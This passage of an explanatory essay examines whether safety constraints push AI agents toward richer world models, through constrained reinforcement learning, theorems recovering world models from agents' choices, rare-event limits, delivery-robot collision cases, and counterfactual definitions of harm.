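# Do Safety Constraints Push Agents Toward Building Richer World Models?

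## The question and the terms it needs

A safety constraint is a requirement, separate from an AI system's task, that the system avoid certain situations or actions, or keep some measure of harm below a limit. A world model is anything that predicts the next state of the environment from its current state and an action. According to a popular argument, safety constraints should push AI systems toward richer world models, because a system must foresee the effects of its actions to avoid causing harm. Foresight is useful for nearly any goal, though, so training a system to be safe may also make it better at planning, including for harmful purposes.

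A delivery robot carries lunch along a pavement. If the operator asks only for speed, the robot needs a map, its own position and some record of how its wheels respond. If the operator adds that it must never knock anyone over, information that barely affected arrival time starts to matter: whether somebody is standing behind the robot, how long it takes to stop on a wet slope, and how a person on crutches reacts when a machine cuts across their path. A robot trained for speed alone would still learn something about pedestrians, because collisions also delay lunch.

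Real robots have failed to avoid collisions with people. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a parking attendant in Tempe, Arizona, is suing Starship Technologies over an accident in 2023. The suit alleges that a robot crossed in front of her and then reversed into her as she walked behind it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes a collision in West Hollywood between a Serve Robotics robot and a man on a mobility scooter. By the company's account, the robot predicts pedestrians' intentions so that it can give way, but this time the prediction system put it in the man's path. A simpler rule then brought the robot to a full stop because it sensed a person close by, and the man, who was accelerating to get around it, ran into it. The robot had two ways of obeying the same constraint,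 one with a forecast and one without, and neither prevented the crash.

The argument goes back at least ten years. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and so knocks over a vase in its way. A designer can penalise breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else in the room that the robot might damage. They thought practical systems were still a long way from being able, in general, to "build a rich enough model to avoid undesired side effects". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included bumping into humans among the things the same robot should avoid. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who chairs the start-up AMI Labs, gave a popular version of the argument in an April 2026 lecture. He said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous", according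 to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

### States, costs and models

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each moment the environment is in some state. For a robot moving among people, the state includes where the robot is, how fast it is rolling and where the people are. The agent takes an action, such as braking, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Reward is a number that measures progress on the task, and cost is a separate number that measures harm, say 1 whenever the robot hits someone and 0 otherwise.

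The standard way to combine the two is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman introduced in 1999. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it, for a single cost, essentially as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

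Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards and costs less weight. The agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost at or below the limit $d$.

The formula limits only an expected value, so if $d$ is above zero, the robot may occasionally hit somebody and still satisfy it. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish this from an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every step. Such hard limits are difficult to learn, and engineers often enforce them with an external filter such as a shield, which checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones.

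A common way to solve the problem is to train the agent on $r-\lambda c$, raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ while the agent is over the limit and lowering it when the agent is under. For any fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary reward problem with one added term, and the objective does not include forecasting. Reward and cost also depend on what actually happens. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both under the environment's true dynamics, which the agent does not know. An agent with a flawed world model can therefore cause collisions it did not predict, and an agent with no world model can still stay under the limit.

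Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any approximation of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, provided its error stays within some bound $\epsilon$. Other authors use the term more loosely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that it now also covers video predictors and even predictive structure hidden inside large policies. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, define the term by function. The prediction can take the form of pixels, objects or abstract numbers, but a purely reactive policy, which goes straight from observation to movement, does not count unless a predicted outcome influences its actions or learning.

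A model-based agent learns an explicit world model and uses it to choose actions or rehearse them. A model-free agent learns its policy, or estimates of future reward, directly from experience. It may also learn a cost critic, which estimates future safety cost without predicting future states. For example, a cost critic can assign a high safety cost to a left turn at a particular corner without predicting where a pedestrian will be. The distinction between the two kinds of agent is less clear than their names imply. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that agents could do without an internal one, but Richens and colleagues, who recount the debate, point to mounting evidence that model-free agents may learn implicit world models.

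The same terms apply to language-model agents, although they are built differently. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It becomes an agent when it "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes. The software around the model, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back in as input. The state is the files, websites and accounts the agent works on, an action is a command or a message, and the language model mostly serves as the policy. The agent's safety constraint is often a sentence in its instructions rather than a numerical cost.

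In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) gives an example of how such an agent does damage. The agent writes a database change that runs without error and does what the user asked, but silently removes a rule that other services depend on. The harm appears a step or two later. For this reason, some developers add a predictive guardrail, which *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes as a component that uses a world model to assess whether an action's likely consequences would break a safety requirement.

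### Four claims in one argument

The argument that safety constraints produce richer world models, and therefore more capable planners, contains four claims, each of which can be true or false without the others.

- (a) Satisfying a safety constraint requires the agent to hold a world model.
- (b) Safety constraints lead designers to add a world model.
- (c) Training under a safety constraint makes a given world model more accurate.
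- (d) The better model raises planning capability, meaning how well the agent finds action sequences that reach goals it was not specifically trained on, harmful goals included.

Madapathi states outright that (a) is true, and that an agent that is to avoid outcomes like the broken database "needs a forward model", which is another name for a world model. A counterexample is a robot that stops whenever its sensors detect a person nearby, since it obeys a constraint without predicting anything. One can reply that the West Hollywood robot did just that and the scooter still hit it, so a reflex may follow a rule without achieving its purpose. But even a good outcome would not show that the agent has a world model. The knowledge that stopping is usually safe may belong to the engineer or be built into the training set-up. *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model* (2025) describes a robot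 trained by trial and error against a simulated pedestrian that the researchers supplied. Such training could produce a policy that reacts correctly but contains no pedestrian model.

Claim (b) is about engineers, and it could hold even if (a) is false. In the slides for the Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) contrasts agents that map a state directly to an action with agents that use a world model to search for a course of action. He proposes building the second kind so that they accomplish tasks "subject to safety guardrails". Efficiency is another reason to use a world model. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) notes that model-free methods often need many interactions to learn safe behaviour. On a real pavement, some of those interactions would injure people, so a designer might reasonably choose a world model as the more efficient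 way to meet a constraint, even though other ways exist.

A good argument for (c) comes from work on planning in general. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that a model only has to be right about what the agent uses it for. A planner typically scores a state by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state that comes next:

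$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions $v$, if this calculation gives the same answer with either model. Adding a function to the set can shrink the class of models equivalent to the true one, but never enlarge it. With enough functions and policies, only the true model is left. A safety constraint arguably adds one such function, the expected future cost. If a robot's model has to get both minutes and collisions right, fewer wrong models will do than if it only has to get minutes right.

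That does not prove (c). Grimm and colleagues show that a new function rules out no additional models if it is a linear combination of functions already in the set. For example, if every delay came from a collision and each collision caused a ten-minute delay, the collision count would be the total delay in minutes divided by ten, so the constraint would add no new requirement for the model. A smaller class of acceptable models also does not guarantee that training will find one of them. In a network of limited size, improving predictions about pedestrians might also worsen predictions about kerbs.

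Whether (d) holds depends largely on what the model has become better at. Precise knowledge of how one particular robot brakes has few other uses. A general ability to forecast how people move is dual use, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful ends, since it would help a rescue team and a stalker alike. Planning can also improve without (c). If a designer installs a world model to meet a safety requirement, the agent may plan better for all sorts of goals even though the constraint never improved the model's accuracy.

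### What "richer" can mean

A world model can be richer than another in accuracy, coverage, horizon or causal depth, and a gain in one may come with a loss in another.

Accuracy is the distance between prediction and outcome, the $\epsilon$ in the definition above. For example, it is the distance between where the model predicts a braking robot will stop and where it does stop. Coverage is the range of situations in which the predictions hold. A model can predict very well on quiet pavements and be useless in a collision because its training data contain no collisions. Safety constraints may widen such gaps in coverage. According to Latyshev and colleagues, an agent has to encounter potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate model, but it would have to know the hazards beforehand to avoid them perfectly. A robot that keeps away from crowds may get better at predicting empty streets while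 learning nothing about crowds.

Horizon is how far ahead the predictions remain usable. When a robot is about to reverse, a forecast of the next tenth of a second shows clear ground, but a three-second forecast may show a person walking into its path. Long forecasts are hard because the model has to predict each step from the one before. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that errors can accumulate over these imagined trajectories, and that an inaccurate future can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

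To explain causal depth, Madapathi uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association is a pattern in the data, such as people tending to slow down near the robot. Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as whether this person will slow down if the robot turns left now. A counterfactual concerns how a particular past case could have gone differently, such as whether a person who fell would have fallen if the robot had waited. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between plausible models and controllable ones, which also predict how interventions change the scene. A forecast that shows the same future whatever the robot does can look convincing, but it can't help the robot choose between braking and swerving.

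To plan, an agent must predict the effects of interventions, but it does not always need special causal methods to do so. Madapathi points out that if the agent sees the full state, and nothing hidden affects both its action and the outcome, then association and intervention give the same answer. An ordinary model can learn that answer from enough data. Causal structure should help most when data are scarce or when the agent considers actions unlike those in its training.

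### An experiment that would settle the accuracy claim

Claim (c), that training under a constraint improves a given world model, can be tested fairly directly. An experimenter would train two agents with the same architecture and the same amount of experience, one with the constraint and one without. The experimenter would then measure how well each agent's model predicts the next state on held-out transitions, which are recorded steps that neither agent trained on, and score the safe and unsafe steps separately.

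The test has to measure prediction rather than behaviour, because an agent can avoid collisions by hardly moving. In synthetic environments whose true rules are known, Madapathi scores each model's three-step forecast against the true outcome and separately counts how often a planner using that model breaks the safety rule. Madapathi also tests the models on actions that change two variables at once, after training them only on actions that change one. The experiments compare different kinds of model rather than constrained and unconstrained training, but the same measurements would work for that comparison. Forecasts over several steps would test horizon, and unfamiliar combinations of actions would give some indication of causal depth.

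The held-out steps should come from the experimenter, who can stage collisions in a simulator. If each agent supplied its own, it would be tested on the kinds of situations it already encounters.

A harder problem is that the constrained agent goes to different places, so even with the same amount of data, its model may differ simply because of what it saw. A second comparison avoids this by training both models on one fixed log of experience, with the cost signal included for only one of them. Any effect that remains comes from the training signal, while an effect that appears only when the agents gather their own data comes from where they went.

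A dummy constraint would also help test whether any additional training signal improves the world model. It would penalize randomly chosen events as often as the real constraint penalizes unsafe ones. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) includes a similar control for language-model agents, comparing training on the true next observation with training on a mismatched one.

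If error fell on the unsafe steps without rising on the safe ones, and the dummy cost produced no such gain, that would support (c). If error fell on the unsafe steps but rose on the safe ones, the constraint would have shifted accuracy from the safe steps to the unsafe ones. If error rose on the unsafe steps, the most likely explanation would be that the agent had avoided danger during training and so learned less about it.

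## Theorems on what a competent agent must know

The best support for claim (a), that an agent needs a world model to satisfy a safety constraint, would be a mathematical proof, because the claim is about necessity. The best-known candidate is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem as the claim that, among the regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible, the simplest must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. Roughly, this means that merging some of the system's states gives the regulator's responses.

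The proof supports a weaker claim than the title. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that the best regulator is deterministic, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count the list of responses as the model, even if every response on it is identical. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging dock follows such a list. Its outcomes are very predictable and it never hits anyone, but it doesn't need to know anything about pedestrians.

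Later authors have repaired the theorem, but their versions reach weaker conclusions. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth shows that an optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then chooses its response, though he notes that the regulator need not actually work out the state internally. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove that an outside observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs are part of the observer's description, so presumably even a thermostat could be interpreted as having them.

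### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues get a much stronger result by requiring the agent to be good at many different goals, including some that take several steps. They prove that anyone who can give such an agent enough goals, and see which action it picks first for each one, can calculate the probabilities that govern its environment.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent fully observes the current state. The transition probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A basic goal consists of a set of target states or actions and a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several basic goals in order, and it may have a choice between such sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or go and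 find an engineer.

Goal depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate, $\delta$, is how far the agent's chance of reaching a goal falls short of the best possible agent's, as a share of the latter. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent has to satisfy

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{agent})\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}P(\text{goal}\mid\pi)$$

For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time.

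Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a robot is to skid when it brakes on a wet slope. The experimenter gives the robot the goal of braking on the slope ten times, returning there after each attempt, and skidding either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The robot must commit to one of these options with its first action, for example by flashing its left light for "at most $k$" or its right light for "more than $k$".

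If the true chance of a skid is 0.3, ten attempts produce more than two skids with probability 0.62, so an ideal robot flashes right when $k$ is 2. The probability of three or fewer skids is 0.65, so it flashes left when $k$ is 3. From this switch, the experimenter infers that the median number of skids is three and estimates the chance of a skid at about three in ten. The experimenter needs only the robot's first action for each value of $k$, so the robot never has to brake. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function, which is a world model.

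A less than ideal robot may switch at the wrong value of $k$, because it can afford to pick the less likely option when the two are nearly equal. Longer goals reduce the effect of such mistakes. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for any $n$ above 1 and any $\delta$ below 1. For an agent with a very low failure rate and very deep goals, they derive a sharper result, in which the error shrinks roughly as $\delta/\sqrt n$ plus $1/n$. Either way, better performance or longer goals imply a more accurate model. Even an agent that fails most of the time must encode an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 on long enough goals.

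They tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and applied a simplified version of the procedure to them. They compared agents by the greatest depth $n$ at which each had an average failure rate of at most 4%. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With questions up to depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most.

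Encouragingly, the method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The procedure used only the agents' choices, but the agents were model-based. The experiment therefore shows that the questions can extract a model, and leaves open whether a model-free agent forms one.

The paper also limits its claim in another way, proving that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Somebody who asked a taxi driver for the best route between enough pairs of addresses could draw a map of the city. The driver might have such a map in mind, or might remember many routes.

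Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that agents with only immediate goals need no world model. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal and the agent's choices carry no information about what happens next. Even where actions do differ, such an agent only has to know which one is most likely to succeed. A robot that must avoid touching anyone in the next tenth of a second has to know that braking is safer than accelerating, but not whether braking works 99% of the time or 60%. Many safety rules are of this kind, such as coming to a full stop when a person is sensed close by, as the West Hollywood robot did.

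### Rare disasters

The error bound is least informative about rare events, and many of the worst accidents are rare. Take a catastrophe that follows a certain action with probability 0.01, and an agent with a failure rate of 0. At depth 101, the permitted error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.01\times0.99}{100}}\approx0.014$$

This error is larger than the probability itself, so the bound allows an estimate of zero. At depth 10,001, the permitted error is about 0.0014, which is small enough to distinguish a probability of one in a hundred from zero. In general, the bound rules out an estimate of zero only when $n$ exceeds roughly $2/P$. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance, the goals would need about two million sub-goals in sequence.

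An agent may know more than a bound guarantees, but in this case the questions are too coarse to distinguish a small chance of a skid from none. Depth 101 allows 50 attempts at braking on the slope. If the chance of a skid is 0.01 per attempt, the robot gets through all 50 without skidding about 60% of the time. A perfect robot therefore prefers "at most zero skids", just as it would if skids were impossible. It answers every question in the series the same way for any skid probability from 0 to about 0.014.

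*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) recovers the model with simpler goals. Each goal offers a choice between two sequences, such as one skid or 50 safe stops in a row. The worst-case error falls faster with depth $n$, at a rate of $\log n/n$, but these goals are even less sensitive to rare events. At depth 101, a perfect agent gives the same answers for every skid probability up to about 0.056.

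A better question would make the robot choose between skidding on a single attempt and getting seven heads in a row from a fair coin, which has a probability of about 0.008. To choose correctly, it would have to know which is more likely. An agent that was competent at every goal up to depth 15 would also have to answer this question, as long as its environment contained a coin. But nobody trains delivery robots on such goals, and their ordinary work gives them little reason to learn the answer. Ignoring a hazard that ruins one delivery in a thousand lowers a robot's success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that agents with imperfect performance or limited goal depth need only learn fairly sparse models, which cover the more common transitions.

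The problem gets worse if the agent only has to do well on average. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version of the theorem under this weaker, more realistic assumption, and also allows policies that choose actions at random. The recovered probabilities are then accurate only on average, which is a weak guarantee for safety. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent could be completely wrong about one of them, perhaps the one in which somebody gets hurt, which would add at most 0.0005 to the average error.

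Nayebi also covers agents that cannot see the full state. Such an agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Nayebi has to exclude sets of bets in which one answer is almost always right, because an agent could do well by always giving that answer. Bets on catastrophes are typically like this. If a robot bets on whether it will injure somebody in the next street, "no" is the best answer whether the risk is one in a million or one in three.

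One solution in the same paper is to let the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds. An experimenter can vary the odds to find where the agent switches, which reveals the probability its choices imply. This works for rare events only if some of the lotteries are very unlikely to pay out. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the least likely one pays out 5% of the time, so an agent that knows only that a risk is below 5% can make every choice correctly.

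Safety constraints could give an agent a reason to learn about rare events. Richens and colleagues measure only the chance of reaching a goal, so a late lunch and a broken leg count the same if each means one failed delivery. If the operator instead treats an injury as 10,000 times worse than a late lunch, knowing about a one-in-a-thousand risk of injury matters more than almost anything else the robot could learn. There is therefore good reason to expect constraints to add some knowledge beyond what the task requires, but that knowledge need not take the form of a world model, since a cost critic can also learn that a street is dangerous.

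### Goals that say "never"

Safety constraints are mostly about what an agent must avoid, whereas the theorem by Richens and colleagues is about goals for an agent to reach. Their notation, linear temporal logic, has an "always" operator, which could express the rule that a robot must always keep clear of people. They describe this operator in an appendix but don't use it in their goals.

The closest thing to a safety constraint in the proof is a task like having a robot brake 50 times without skidding. This resembles a limit on skidding, but it requires the robot to take the risky action 50 times. Under an ordinary constraint, the robot could choose another street. If the constraint were its only goal, it could stay in its dock forever and score perfectly without learning anything.

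The theorem also excludes irreversible harm, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A broken vase can therefore always be restored, and a dead person can always be revived. Nayebi makes the same assumption in the version for fully observed environments. This simplification is standard in reinforcement learning, but it excludes the outcomes that a safety constraint is most likely to address.

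Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, but the goals used in the proof are very different from safety constraints. The agent makes one informed choice at the start, between the two options in the goal. After that, the best policy in the proof moves at random until it has been in the right situation often enough. This works because the goals have no time limit and nothing that happens on the way counts against the agent. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. A penalty for harm done on the way might well make it false too, since a robot moving through traffic at random would soon incur that penalty.

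Another difficulty is that the theorem relies on a varied set of goals, while a single fixed constraint such as "never hit anyone" supplies one requirement for the whole environment. For each transition, the proof uses only about $n$ of the goals up to depth $n$, but it needs a separate series of goals for each transition. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) gives a related theorem for agents that are competent across a given distribution of tasks, and derives only a partial world model from that competence.

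*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that when an agent has just one objective, an optimal policy contains $n\log m$ bits of information about the environment, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. That is also the number of bits needed to write down one action for every state. With 20 states and 5 actions, it comes to about 46 bits, far too few to specify 2,000 transition probabilities with any precision.

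The result holds for any reward that is not constant, including one with a fixed collision penalty, so the optimal policy still contains about 46 bits. By this measure, the penalty can change which facts about the environment the policy reflects, but not how much information it holds in total. The calculation applies only to the policy, and an agent may have learned much more while finding it.

An agent would need to know more to satisfy a family of constraints with different limits. Suppose an operator keeps changing the permitted risk of a collision and expects the robot to take the fastest route within each limit. The limit then works much like the lottery in Nayebi's bets. As the limit becomes stricter, the robot has to abandon one route after another, and the points at which it switches reveal its estimate of each route's risk. But this shows only that the robot can estimate the risk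 of whole routes, which a cost critic could also do.

Richens and colleagues suggest one way danger could force an agent to have a world model. If it had to solve their tasks without repeated attempts, "perhaps due to risk of death", it could not learn each task by trial and error. It would have to keep its failure rate low from the start, which, by the theorem, would require a world model. They offer this as a simple explanation of how a wide range of cognitive abilities could have evolved without any special pressure, such as from social life.

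The explanation depends on the variety of the tasks as well as the danger. A mouse that has to find food, water and shelter in an unfamiliar field with an owl overhead would benefit from a model of the field, but a mouse that only has to survive the owl can freeze whenever a large shadow passes over it. It doesn't have to learn this response by trial and error, because the response evolved through natural selection.

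### Constraints that must hold in new conditions

Designers usually want a safety constraint to hold in conditions the agent never met in training. For example, a robot trained in Arizona should still avoid people when it snows. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model, which predicts the effects of interventions on the environment.

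In their set-up, an agent observes some variables, makes a single decision and receives a utility that depends on its decision and the state of the environment. The environment may then change in ways that fix a variable at one value, for example, or shift it by a constant. The proof assumes that one can look up the agent's policy for any such change and for random mixtures of changes. By adjusting the proportions of a mixture and noting where the best decision flips, one can work out which variables cause which, and how strongly. This is the same basic method as counting skids until the robot switches lights. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has errors proportional to the shortfall and may omit weak causal links.

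Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to show that adapting to new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose a robot makes deliveries on a street where rain wets the pavement. To plan deliveries under the usual conditions, it only has to predict how often rain and wet pavement occur together. If a cleaning crew hoses down the street on a sunny day, the robot has to know that wet pavement does not cause rain, or it may wait for a storm to pass.

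The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, which limits its support for the argument about safety. It applies to a system that labels X-rays, because the label does not change the bone. It does not apply to a robot that runs somebody over, because the robot has changed its environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

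Even with that extension, the theorem requires nearly the best possible performance under every change, which is more than a safety constraint usually requires. A robot that stops whenever something looks unfamiliar may obey its constraint in snow, in fog and during a street carnival, but it would deliver few lunches and so fall well short of the theorem's standard. An operator who wants both safety and prompt delivery in all those conditions is asking for something much closer to that standard.

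### What an agent must remember

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent's policy can depend directly on how the environment has changed. Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to learn about these changes from experience. They prove that if two hidden conditions call for different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that performs nearly optimally in both must have a different memory under each condition when it reaches that situation. They also show that if the agent's memory contains enough information to estimate the value of suitable test goals, it contains enough to reconstruct an approximate model of the local dynamics.

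ForkWorld tests this in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork and the goal is at the end of one arm. In one version, the actions for up and down have swapped effects, and the agent receives no sign of which version it is in. Always committing to one arm would succeed half the time. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often dithered at the fork until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time.

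The researchers then tried to read the hidden condition from each agent's internal state. When an agent first reached the fork, they did no better than chance, as expected, because the corridor gives no clue. After an agent with memory had tried an arm and come back, they were right at least 97% of the time. They also trained a decoder to predict the next state at the fork from the agent's memory and its action. For a recurrent network that observed only states, the decoder was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a guess that ignored the memory.

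Agents with better models did not always perform better. The most successful agent with memory, which kept a record of its last few steps, reached the goal 88% of the time. The decoder's error for that agent was 33%, about twice the error for the recurrent network, which succeeded 75% of the time. With only eight training runs per agent, the difference in success rates could be due to chance.

The theorem applies only when no single action is good enough in both of the hidden conditions. If one action suits both, the agent can forget which condition it is in. This matters for safety constraints because a cautious action often suits both. Suppose a child has run behind one of several parked vans. A robot that crawls past every van will avoid the child without remembering which van it was. If the operator also insists on fast delivery, crawling past all of them takes too long, and the robot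 has to remember where the child went.

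## Does avoiding harm take more knowledge than pursuing reward?

An agent that pursues reward has to know which actions tend to turn out well. To avoid harm, it may also need to know what would have happened otherwise, because people usually judge harm by that comparison. A doctor harms a patient who would have been better off without the treatment, and outcome statistics do not show which patients those are. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that an agent therefore cannot reliably avoid harm unless it can reason about such alternatives. However, control engineers have found safety rules that an agent can learn and follow without predicting anything.

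### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%. Both treatments lead to 80% survival, yet doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, because everyone who dies after taking it would also have died without it.

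The harm calculation assumes that each patient has three independent hidden traits. Half of all patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only patients who are resistant and not robust, and they would have died untreated. Treatment 2 kills everyone who is allergic. Half of those patients are robust, so 10% of all patients die from treatment 2 but would have lived without it.

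Counterfactual harm is how much worse off someone is than they would have been had the agent taken a default action, which in this case is giving no treatment. For an action $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$, it is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ is an outcome it might have led to, and $U$ is the utility, or how good the result is for the person. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, each death after treatment 2 has a harm of 0.5, the chance that the patient would have lived untreated. Since 20% of patients die, the average harm per patient is 0.1.

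Benefit has the same definition with the two utilities swapped, and the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility gains 0.3 either way and has no reason to prefer one to the other. Richens, Beard and Thompson therefore propose that it maximise a harm-penalised utility,

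$$V(a,x,y)=U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the agent dislikes causing harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$, so any positive $\lambda$ favours treatment 1.

Even a perfectly accurate world model, as defined so far, would not help with this choice, because it would predict an 80% chance of survival after either treatment. To choose between them, an agent needs to know how the same patient would respond to each treatment, which next-state probabilities do not include. Avoiding counterfactual harm therefore requires deeper causal knowledge rather than more accurate predictions.

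Ordinary predictions would be enough if the agent could observe more. If a blood test revealed all three traits, for example, the agent could predict each patient's outcome under each option and choose one that works. Only the 4% of patients who are resistant, allergic and not robust would die, and they would have died untreated too. Maximising survival would then harm nobody.

### Objectives based on outcomes alone

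A simpler way to make an agent prefer treatment 1 is to penalise deaths after treatment 2 more heavily. The agent then needs no counterfactuals, and this works as long as the effects of the two drugs don't change.

Suppose a new manufacturing process changes both drugs. Treatment 2 now kills only patients who would have died anyway. Treatment 1 now saves everyone who would have died, but kills two in five of those who would have recovered. The survival rates are still 80% for both drugs and 50% without treatment. The extra penalty still steers the agent towards treatment 1, which now kills 20% of all patients, all of whom would have recovered without it. Retraining would not correct this, because the new data look the same as the old.

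Richens, Beard and Thompson prove a general version of this result in their Theorem 4. It covers any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, provided that the person's utility depends at least partly on the outcome. For every such objective, some change in the environment would make the agent prefer a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would do less harm with at least as much expected utility. The usual objective in safe reinforcement learning, reward minus weighted cost, is of this type. The harm-penalised utility avoids the problem because the agent recalculates its harm term from a causal model of the new environment. The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not how likely it is.

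Penalising risk cannot replace penalising harm. In another of their examples, Alice has invested \$80 and expects a return of \$100, give or take \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds \$10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance resizes or cancels the investment and never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, because it is also penalised for market swings it did not cause. An assistant that penalises harm multiplies the investment by 20 when $\lambda$ is below about 12 and makes the trade when $\lambda$ is higher.

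They also apply their method to real trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. A patient counts as harmed if their symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug, so side effects are not counted. The most effective dose is 19.3 mg a day, and setting $\lambda$ to 100 lowers the recommended dose to 17.3 mg. Compared with the most effective dose, giving up 0.2% of the effect halves the harm, and giving up 2% removes 90% of it.

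Those figures depend on an assumed causal model. No patient can take two doses and no dose at the same time, so the trials cannot show directly how one person's responses to them are related. The example still shows how a plausible substitute, penalising variance, can fail. At first it also leads to lower, less harmful doses, but if untreated patients start to vary more than treated ones, it selects a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the best one.

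### A dispute about what harm is

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) reject this definition of harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They compare the outcome with a default level of utility rather than with the result of a default action. On their account, an action harms someone if it actually causes an outcome below that level in place of a better one.

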